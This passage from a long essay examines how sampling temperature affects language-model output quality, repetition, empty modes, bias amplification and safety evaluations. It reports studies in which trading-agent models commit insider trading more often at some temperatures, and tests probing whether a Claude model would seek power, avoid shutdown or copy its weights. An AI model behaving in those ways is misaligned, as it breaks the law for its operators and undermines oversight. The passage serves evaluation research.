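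Lowering the temperature at each token can also lead to the same kind of output. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search to have GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns, it got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones, each repetition raised the probability the model assigned to another repetition.

Lowering the temperature makes such a loop harder to leave. Suppose that after a few repetitions the model has a 90% chance of starting the phrase again and a 10% chance of moving on. At T = 1, it moves on after ten rounds on average. At T = 0.5, the chance of moving on falls to 1.2%, and the average rises to 82 rounds. But a lower temperature can also make the loop less likely to begin, because the first repetition is usually improbable.

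Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling failed too. It continued the unicorn story with gibberish, and its text was generally less likely under the model than human text. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable but together are sampled too often. GPT-2 at T = 1 therefore did not imitate human writing faithfully, and a little sharpening could bring the likelihood of its text closer to that of human text. Lowering the temperature did this, but it also reduced variety and increased repetition. Top-p sampling came closest to the human level of likelihood.

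Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view of top-p from ratings of nearly 10,000 samples. When they prioritized variety, all the common sampling methods did about equally well, but top-p did best when they prioritized quality.

### Empty translations

The likeliest translations can be terrible, even though a translation has to match its source, which leaves less room for rambling. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the exact mode, the model's most likely German translation, for each of 2,169 English sentences. Their method starts with a complete translation from beam search, then explores every partial translation, dropping any that is already less likely than the best complete one. This works because adding a token can never raise a text's probability.

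They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most likely translation, or mode, was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search did well because it usually failed to find the mode. A larger and better-tuned model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Empty modes were most common for long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens.

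Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to rule out the empty translation. When they required a translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, exact search often returned one just over that limit. But when they required the same length as the human translation, the most likely translations scored 37.9 and beam search scored 37.0. They ran this test on about half of the sentences because exact search with a fixed length is slow. Likelihood was therefore a good guide for choosing among translations of the right length, even though it was a poor guide to how long a translation should be.

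### Whether a perfect imitator would escape

These failures may not all be model errors that better training would remove. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model would often have a bad mode, because the training data contains a little noise that is less varied than the good text. MAP, or maximum a posteriori, is a name for choosing the mode.

Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a fraction ε of the training examples are instead drawn from ten bad texts, such as a blank page. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2^100, and each bad text has probability ε/10. A bad text is more likely than any good abstract unless ε is below about 8 in 10^30. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most likely output is a bad text, although plain sampling would produce one only once in a trillion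 tries. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations and ten bad ones, the most likely output stays good until a third of the data is bad.

Working out the abstract example at other temperatures shows how suddenly the bad texts take over under sequence-level cooling:

| Sequence-level temperature | Share of outputs that are bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 47,000 |
| 0.6 | 20% |
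| 0.5 | more than 99.999% |

A developer testing this sampler at T = 0.7 would see almost nothing wrong, but it would be useless at T = 0.5.

Token-level cooling has the opposite effect here. Suppose each bad text begins with its own unusual token, while the good abstracts begin with one of two equally common tokens. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares the tiny probability of each bad text's first token, which reduces the share of bad texts to about 2 in 10^25. A deployed system is largely safe from this kind of noise as long as the first token leading to it is improbable.

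Yoshida and colleagues also describe noise that has the reverse effect. If a model is trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a plain sample contains ten misspellings on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. The mode has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. If each word has only one possible misspelling, lowering the token-level temperature to T = 0.5 reduces the average to 1.2 misspellings per story, and 29% of stories have none.

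Lowering the temperature therefore removes errors that take many different forms and, at the level of whole texts, amplifies errors that recur in the same wording. Text that people copy and paste, such as blank forms and scam messages, recurs in this way. These repeated errors are the greater safety concern because they can be too rare to appear in any test at T = 1 but become more common at lower temperatures.

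Yoshida and colleagues tested whether real models fit this account by using exact search to find their modes, or most likely outputs. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese-to-English translation model and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of prompts, respectively. Some of their non-empty modes were also bad. Alpaca's was sometimes a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

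Differences between inputs support this explanation. As source sentences got longer, the translation model gave the empty translation a lower probability, yet it was the mode more often. Longer sentences have many more good translations, so the probability of each one fell even further. When LLaMA-7B's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

Once junk outputs were excluded, the likeliest outputs were mostly good. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the likeliest text of a given length, up to 12 tokens, in the translation model and a story-writing model. These texts were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a full sentence. For longer texts, they used a classifier to steer beam search away from bad outputs. The resulting texts were likelier than those from ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better.

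This is good evidence that likelihood can rank ordinary text well. But the remedy works only against faults someone has identified in advance, and the safety argument is mainly about harms nobody has thought to measure.

### Power sampling

The strongest evidence that likely outputs are good comes from mathematics, programming and science questions, where an answer is right or wrong. Power sampling is designed to draw whole answers from the sequence-level tempered distribution. Karan and Du approximate this distribution by repeatedly rewriting answers, using an exponent of 4 (T = 0.25).

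The sampler first writes a block of 192 tokens with ordinary token-level cooling. It then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end. Apart from a correction for how likely the sampler is to propose each version, it always accepts a rewrite that is more likely than the original, and it accepts one that is half as likely 1 time in 16 (one half to the fourth power). After ten rounds of rewriting, it adds the next block. It never checks whether the answer is right. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

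Karan and Du compared this with plain sampling, token-level cooling, and the same models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | T = 1 | Token-level T = 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
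|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, without any training. Its biggest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is weak evidence of its merits because the trained model did worse than the untrained one on that benchmark.

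Sharpening helped less consistently with open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges general helpfulness, token-level cooling lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59. Both methods raised Phi-3.5-mini's score, and token-level cooling raised it slightly more.

Karan and Du also varied the exponent and found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at 4 and changed little above 2. They caution that maximizing likelihood outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

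### Selecting likely answers

Talwar and colleagues accept that power samplers improve accuracy, but argue that they do so mainly by searching for likely answers rather than by sampling accurately from the tempered distribution. To test this, they wrote a much cruder method that generates 16 answers in parallel at a token-level temperature of 0.25. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely answers and copies them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 70.6% with a power sampler.

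Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) give some evidence in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that better sampling does help. They noticed that rewriting from a random position mostly changes small details, because important decisions, such as which method of proof to use, tend to come early. Their sampler is more likely to restart at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply. It produced more probable answers than the original power sampler and was more accurate in nearly all of their tests.

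They also compared it with drawing many complete answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token, using roughly the same number of tokens for each method. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons when those answers came from plain sampling, and in five of six when they came from token-level cooling. These results are evidence against the idea that any crude selection method would do as well, though Talwar and colleagues used a different selection scheme and partly different models.

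All three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500:

| Study | T = 1 | Token-level T = 0.25 | Best likelihood-based method without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Talwar and colleagues | 39.0% | 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 35.9% | 62.3% | 71.9% |

The cooled scores agree closely, but the scores for plain sampling differ by 14 points. The size of the gain from cooling therefore depends on details of the test, such as the prompt or how the grader reads an answer. In each study, though, ordinary token-level cooling, a setting that deployed systems already have, accounts for at least 60% of the total gain.

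The gains vary by task and model. On GPQA, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.4% with plain sampling, 29.5% with token-level cooling and 30.2% with their sampler. Talwar and colleagues found that cooling lowered the instruction-tuned version's GPQA score from 35.9% to 35.1%. On MATH500, cooling raised the instruction-tuned version's score by 2.3 points and the base version's by 24.

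Even a large gain in benchmark scores shows only that cooling removes errors, as we would expect from the vote among chess players. The scores don't measure whether the model still behaves like the people it learned from, because a right answer gets the same credit whether or not people would have written it.

### When plain tempering is the best choice

Likelihood helps on some tasks and misleads on others. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) work out a condition for when to trust it. They look for the sampler most likely to produce at least one answer that passes a test in k tries, given a minimum entropy, which keeps the answers varied, and a limit on how implausible the answers can be on average.

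The best sampler multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with the chance of eventually passing, and then applies a temperature. That chance is usually unknown. But the extra factor is unnecessary if success depends on likelihood in a straight line:

U(x) = s × L(x) + c + r(x)

Here U(x) is 1 if the answer x passes and 0 if it fails, L(x) is its average log-likelihood per token, s and c are constants, and r(x) is the difference between U(x) and the line's prediction. If r is always zero and s is positive, any sampler's average success is s times its average log-likelihood, plus c, so raising likelihood also produces more right answers. Zhang and colleagues proved that sequence-level tempering raises likelihood the most among samplers with a given entropy. Under these assumptions it is therefore the best choice, and token-level temperature can only approximate it.

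For example, with s = 0.5 and c = 0.9, answers with an average log-likelihood of −0.5 are right 65% of the time, and those at −0.3 are right 75% of the time. (These are averages over many answers, since a single answer can only pass or fail.)

Papagiannis and colleagues also allow for an imperfect fit. If r never exceeds ε in size, tempering gives a success rate within 2ε of the best possible. For pass-or-fail tests, this guarantee usually rules nothing out, because a right answer and a wrong one can have the same likelihood. In that case ε is at least 0.5, which allows a shortfall of 100 percentage points.

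A weaker, more realistic condition is that only the share of right answers at each level of likelihood follows the line. Tempering is then still the best sampler that uses only likelihood, because any such sampler treats equally likely answers alike. A sampler with other information about which answers are right could do better.

Papagiannis and colleagues tested three models on two sets of programming problems. Choosing the temperature from the theory worked about as well as tuning it by trial and error. A third method, which also used a trained estimate of whether the program would eventually pass, scored best in 16 of 18 comparisons. Its advantage was largest for a small Qwen model on one of the sets, where it solved 54.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with 36.7% for the tuned temperature. Each comparison used only 64 problems, so the smaller differences may be noise.

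Their method checks the condition by fitting the line to answers sampled at T = 1, which could easily miss a likelihood trap. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, more than 99.5% of plain samples lay on the side where quality rises with likelihood, so a line fitted to them would slope upwards and not show that quality falls at higher likelihoods. The theory also compares only texts of equal length, which rules out the empty reply by assumption. To find out whether a lower temperature is safe, a developer has to look at outputs sampled at that temperature.

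### Training a model on its own likelihood

Training can push a model towards its most likely outputs more thoroughly than a sampler can. Talwar and colleagues used their reinforcement learning on log-likelihood to study the tempered distribution, raising the exponent in stages from 1.5 to 4.

The result depended on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with token-level cooling, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. These were its best scores with any method. Phi-3.5-mini gained about two points on MATH500, less than with a power sampler, and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving very short replies, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

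This collapse is the same result found in translation. The approximate samplers had avoided it only because they never reached their target distribution. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by teaching it how long an answer should be, which fits the lower rate of empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco.

Mittal and colleagues' models, whose accuracy rose and then fell sharply, also failed by giving replies that were too short. This failure is fairly harmless because anyone can see it. A bias towards likely but subtly wrong answers would be harder to notice.

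Other work on training with internal signals has had better results. Talwar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewarding a model for its own confidence could match reinforcement learning with checked answers on the same kind of problem. But they also cite work in which mathematical accuracy improved under rewards that had little or even negative relation to correctness. A gain from training on confidence is therefore weak evidence that confident answers are right.

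Talwar and colleagues found that training with an exponent of 1.5, or T = 0.67, also raised the chance that at least one of a large number of answers to a problem was right. Higher exponents lowered it. Mild sharpening seems to make the model more likely to give correct answers that are rare at T = 1. Stronger sharpening concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer, which helps a single attempt but makes later attempts less likely to succeed where the first failed.

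### Loops and outdated answers in newer models

Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, which gives loops more room to develop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that these models loop at low temperatures, and traces this partly to small errors in what they learn. In one experiment, a model had to explore the paths leading from a starting point, ideally without trying any path twice. With greedy decoding, it got 44.43% of the answers right and had an average looping count of 11.84, where 1 means that it never retried a path.

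The model's errors were correlated over time. When it returned to the starting point, it tended to repeat its earlier mistake, so greedy decoding sent it down the same path. The argument that lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote relies on errors being scattered, which isn't true of a single model's errors on successive visits.

Suppose that at each visit the model assigns a 60% probability to a path it has already tried, 30% to the right path and 10% to another path. Over five visits, sampling at T = 1 finds the right path at least once 83% of the time. At T = 0.25 this falls to 26%, and greedy decoding never finds it.

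In the experiments, a higher temperature reduced looping but did not fix the underlying errors. When the researchers instead built a margin of 0.1 into the training distribution, greedy decoding stopped looping and got every answer right. Greedy decoding can therefore work perfectly when the correct choice is far enough ahead of the others that the model's errors don't change which one ranks first.

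A likely answer can also be wrong because the world has changed since the model was trained. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing scripts that build objects in Blender, a 3D modelling program, at a temperature of 0.7 where the provider allowed it. The main results leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano because fewer than 10% of the scripts they wrote from text prompts ran. About 85% of their failures came from commands that had changed between versions 4 and 5 of Blender.

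An outdated command may well be the most likely one, because it appears in years of training text. Lowering the temperature would then make the mistake more common, and raising it would mostly add other mistakes. Telling the model what went wrong is more effective, because it changes which command is most likely. When Gao and colleagues showed 11 other models the error message and allowed up to two more attempts, the share of scripts that ran rose from about 70% to 97%.

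## Evidence on whether harm lies in common or in rare behaviour

A change in sampling temperature can make more answers correct and still increase harm. Lowering the temperature makes a harmful response rarer if the model usually gives a different one, as with the invasive grass in the farming example, but more common if the harmful response is the most likely one. People tend to see cooling as an improvement when they have rare harms in mind and as a danger when they are thinking of common ones.

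When there are only two possible responses, lowering the temperature makes a harmful response more likely if its probability is already above 50%. When there are more, this can happen at a lower probability if the harmless responses are split among many wordings, as in the medicine example.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can measure how often the models fail to refuse at each temperature. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) measured this for nine instruction-tuned models from six families, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. It also tested the models with their weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, since companies often compress models to cut costs. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations, or about 2,000 from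 each.

Raising the temperature sometimes changed the average rate of harmful responses only modestly while making decisions much less stable from one sample to the next. The effect was strong for the more vulnerable models, and the measure of instability reached 53.0% at T = 1. Compression mattered less, and at 4 bits seven of the nine models gave harmful responses no more often than before. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Compression and a high temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

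A model's average compliance rate can stay the same across temperatures even when its responses to individual requests change a great deal. Suppose that at T = 1 a model complies with one harmful request 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. Near T = 0 it always complies with the first and never with the second. The average is 50% at both temperatures, but at T = 1 the model may comply with or refuse either request.

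Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern in four small models. Larsen gave each model 876 plainly harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in total. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels at one temperature were not all the same.

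| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, so the first row reflects rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling. Decisions were less stable at T = 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that this may be because some of the text was too incoherent to help anyone.

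The unstable requests were mostly ones where the right response is debatable. Requests for copyrighted text got full compliance 45.9% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of them were unstable across the 20 runs, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Lowering the temperature can change little on requests that a model refuses almost every time, so it matters most for those the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

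Other results also differ by model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 and found that the higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score of models based on Llama but had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral.

### One insider-trading scenario

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, found much larger effects in *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025). The paper tested six models in a published scenario about insider trading. Each model works as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy, receives a tip about a secret merger, and has to decide whether to use it.

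DeepSeek broke the law in about 3% of runs at T = 0 and about 50% at T = 0.5. Qwen's rate rose from about 3% to about 25%. Mistral's rate started high and fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models almost never broke the law at any temperature.

These differences are too large to be chance if Aithos ran about as many trials as in its next experiment, which used 300 per variant. With 300 trials, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Repeated runs at T = 0 also varied by 3% to 10%, much less than DeepSeek's change.

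The steepest rise came below T = 0.3, which suggests that the harmful choice was only slightly less likely than the top choice. Suppose a model has two options and gives the illegal trade a probability of 48% at T = 1. It makes the trade 46% of the time at T = 0.5, 31% at T = 0.1 and 2% at T = 0.02. A small change in the prompt could make the illegal trade the more likely option, and greedy decoding would then choose it every time. This is only a rough picture, because the real decision followed written reasoning, but it would explain how a model can look safe at T = 0 and make the illegal trade half the time at T = 0.5.

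The follow-up, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, shows how easily the decision changed. At T = 0.7, Llama 3.3 broke the law in 43.0% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Results varied far more between different wordings of the scenario than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

A third post, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, tested 200 rewritten versions of the scenario, running each 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 broke the law more than 85% of the time with the published wording, but 1% of the time with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it 0% of the time with much shorter versions and about 30% of the time with slightly shorter ones. The temperature results therefore describe one scenario whose exact wording may provoke unusual behaviour. With different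 wording, lowering the temperature could have the opposite effect on the same model.

All these tests are only indirect evidence about pure imitators, because developers had already trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Where this post-training works, refusal is the most likely response, and lowering the temperature makes it even more likely. The benefit then comes from the developers' choice of what the model should normally do. A model that only imitates people refuses as often as they would, so if most people would help with a harmful request, lowering the temperature makes the model help more often.

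### Biases that the majority shares

Translation systems are closer to pure imitators, because they can learn from human translations alone. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang et al., 2020) compared human translations with the output of such systems at different temperatures. At T = 1, word frequencies differed between the output and human translations by about as much as between two sets of human translations. A simple classifier could not distinguish these samples from human translations, but it identified translations produced by beam search with more than 60% accuracy.

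As the temperature fell, the translations exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training data, favouring whichever gender was more common in each language. English translations used more male pronouns, while German translations used more "sie", which is common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

Roberts and colleagues also found that where the human translator wrote "she", the system did too 35% of the time when sampling and 4% of the time with beam search. Beam search often replaced female pronouns with male ones and never did the opposite. But this comparison overstates the effect of the search, because the researchers matched the two methods' BLEU scores by using a barely trained model for beam search and a fully trained one for sampling.

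Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain why such a bias can grow. If two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses, but nobody can tell them from the doctors, a system that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, while one that samples at T = 1 keeps the proportion at two-thirds. If people then post the labelled photos online, the next system learns from them. At T = 0.5, a system that learns only from its predecessor's labels squares the odds of the label "nurse" each time, so the share of people labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 80%, 94% and 99.6% in three rounds.

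In practice, people keep adding their own labels, which limits the drift. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and people supply m new labels for every k from the model, the total drift never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. When the model supplies 80% of new labels, the limit is 5δ. Sampling labels from an accurate model keeps δ small, but always choosing the most likely label may not.

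A test of this used a system that labels the people in photos of activities such as cooking. For activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled the person a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure reached 97%. For activities where most of the people were men, the labels shifted towards men. The limit is useless here because five times the initial error of 20 percentage points is 100.

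In another of their experiments, a common fault grew while a rarer one shrank. They repeatedly retrained GPT-2 on a mixture of human text and its own completions, generated with either top-p sampling at 0.9 or beam search. Beam search tended to repeat quotation marks, and the average number of them per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 after 13 rounds. With top-p it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. But the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search and didn't change with top-p. Toxic text made up only 23% of the training data, so favouring likely text made toxic completions rarer.

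Older studies of bias in generated text seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that greedy decoding gave GPT-2 disproportionately high ratios between groups. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found that beam search and greedy decoding looked the least biased on scores where zero means no bias. Those two methods also produced the least varied text, and a sampler that writes nearly the same bland sentence about everyone can score close to zero. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) found that settings with more varied output also produced more negative text about people. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce open hostility, which is fairly rare, while still strengthening a stereotype that most of the text shares.

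The clearest measurement of the temperature formula's effect on a stereotype comes from diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had such models write stories about people in 60 occupations. They measured the probability that the model assigned to a female main character before it wrote anything, then counted how often it wrote one. In theory, sampling at temperature T multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. With a sampler that chooses which blank to fill before it draws the word, the measured multiplier fell roughly as 1/T between T = 0.3 and T = 1.3.

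Setting the temperature to one doesn't guarantee a faithful sample from every kind of model, since LLaDA's default sampler amplifies the majority even at T = 1. It draws a word for every blank but keeps only the most probable draws, so it discards a less likely "she" more often than a likely "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this alone reduces a 40% option to 22%. The multiplier stayed above 1.4 at every temperature they tried.

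For comparison, they tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time. Greedy decoding raised its overall share of female characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The overall share can change little even when the shares within occupations change a lot. If 90% of nurses and 20% of mechanics in the stories were women, always choosing the more likely gender would change those shares to 100% and 0%, but their average would fall only from 55% to 50%.

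*Computer says 'no'* (2023) had ChatGPT screen job applicants and found that temperature had no significant effect on its ethnic bias. Sampling can do little to amplify a bias that is already near-certain, and a bias that appears as a slightly lower score for every applicant in a group may not depend on sampling at all.

The same exaggeration appears when models answer opinion surveys in place of people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that lowering the temperature makes the models' answers match real ones less closely under every prompting method tested. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) finds that at low temperatures, models choose nearly the same option every time on several questions. Higher temperatures largely fix this but also produce more invalid answers, so the paper uses T = 0.9 in its tests.

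Raising the temperature can't restore opinions that the model has almost stopped expressing. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the variety of answers in bits, where 2.32 means that all five options are equally common. Real people scored 2.20, and models with no information about the respondent scored 1.24. Conditioning the models on a different questionnaire raised their score to 2.01 at the same temperature, and raising the temperature never helped as much.

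Groups of models can amplify a shared bias further. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), models read one another's answers and revised their own. At low temperatures, they started with similar answers, agreed quickly and ended up strongly biased. Higher temperatures weakened both the agreement and the bias.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found almost no effect of temperature in a similar setting. The probability that an agent adopted an opinion, given how many others held it, was nearly the same at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If each choice had been a single draw from fixed probabilities, the log-odds at T = 0.1 would have been five times those at T = 0.5. Most of the variation must therefore have come from another source, such as differences between prompts, which lowering the temperature doesn't remove.

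### Rare failures in a billion samples

For a rare harm, the number of samples matters as much as the rate. An output with a probability of one in a million appears about 1,000 times in a billion samples at T = 1. If it depends on a single choice between it and one very likely alternative, it appears about 215 times at T = 0.9 and three times at T = 0.7. At T = 0.5, the chance that it appears at all in a billion samples is about one in a thousand. Lowering the temperature is most effective in this case, where even a small reduction prevents most occurrences.

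Lowering the temperature doesn't suppress every improbable text, though. Suppose a text results from six choices in a row, each among ten equally likely tokens. Its probability is also one in a million, but it stays the same at every temperature above zero because the ten tokens at each step remain equally likely.

A harm can also be rare because few prompts lead to it. Suppose that at T = 1, one prompt in 100,000 has a 60% chance of producing a harmful answer, and every other prompt has a one-in-a-million chance. A billion prompts would produce about 7,000 harmful answers at T = 1, 6,900 at T = 0.5 and 10,000 near T = 0. Lowering the temperature eliminates nearly all the harmful answers that were unlikely for their prompts, but makes a harmful answer almost certain where it was already the most likely one.

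*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict such failures from small tests. The method estimates the probability p that each prompt produces bad behaviour, rather than only checking whether it does. To model how the highest probability in a set of prompts grows with the size of the set, it converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the highest scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives the forecast for a larger set.

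For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The line then implies that −log p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. If the model has only two possible answers, the worst prompt behaves as follows:

| Number of prompts | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
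| 10 million | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 100 million | 55% | 59% | 100% |

At 10 million prompts greedy decoding still looks perfectly safe, but at 100 million it reliably fails on at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misaligned actions by writing 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a Claude model different jobs and personalities. The model answered two-option questions about whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or move its own weights elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

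They also forecast how many sets of instructions would push a harmful answer above 50%, the point at which greedy decoding would choose it. When no set in the small test did so, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The forecasts are useful mainly for judging orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that people will use the model much as it was used in the test. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

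### What testing at a low temperature misses

Developers often test at T = 0 because the results are easier to reproduce. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's most common decision on a request 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

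Three samples are enough to find a model's usual decision but not its rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time at T = 1 and otherwise refuses, three samples have only a 14% chance of including a failure. If the model is choosing between just two responses, a tester needs 59 samples at T = 1 and 1,083 at T = 0.5 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Under greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time, so no number of samples would reveal the failure.

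Testing only near T = 0 can miss a harmful response that is almost as likely as the top one. That does no harm if everyone uses the model at the tested temperature with similar prompts. But developers who build on a model can often choose their own temperature, and rewording a prompt can make the harmful response the most likely one. Testing only at T = 1 can underestimate how common a harmful response will be at lower temperatures, because one seen in 60% of samples at T = 1 appears in nearly all samples close to T = 0.

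Misalignment tests often use a single sampling setting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which studies models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, samples their answers at T = 1 with no top-p cutoff. Its rates measure how often misaligned answers occur at that setting, but not whether lowering the temperature would make them rarer or more common. To predict that, a tester needs to know how likely a misaligned answer is for each prompt, compared with the alternatives.

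A tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure how often a harmful output would occur without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues did this for specific answers, which takes one pass through the model. If the harm depends on a single token, the same probabilities give its rate at every temperature. For longer behaviour, the tester still has to sample many times. A thousand samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and a rate just below that would still produce nearly three million failures in a billion samples.

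## Whether temperature one still means copying people in current models

Sampling at temperature one reproduces whatever distribution the model has learned. In a base model, which has only been through the imitation stage, that distribution approximates what people write. But developers post-train the models they release, often in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate a chosen set of example answers. Preference training then moves it towards answers that raters like, using either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards correct ones in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Each step changes the probabilities the sampler draws from, so a model can move a long way from human behaviour even at temperature one.

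The effect of a given temperature also depends on the model's weights. If a developer doubled every score that a model's final layer gives to the possible next tokens, T = 1 would produce the same probabilities that T = 0.5 did before.

### How a reward tilts the distribution

RLHF commonly maximizes the average reward minus b points for every nat of KL divergence from the starting distribution p. The steps that led from a log-likelihood reward to a temperature work for any reward r(x), and the best distribution is

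q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/b) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the same formula. Each output starts with its old probability, and the reward tilts the distribution towards outputs that score well. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by 7.4 if b = 0.5, and by about 22,000 if b = 0.1.

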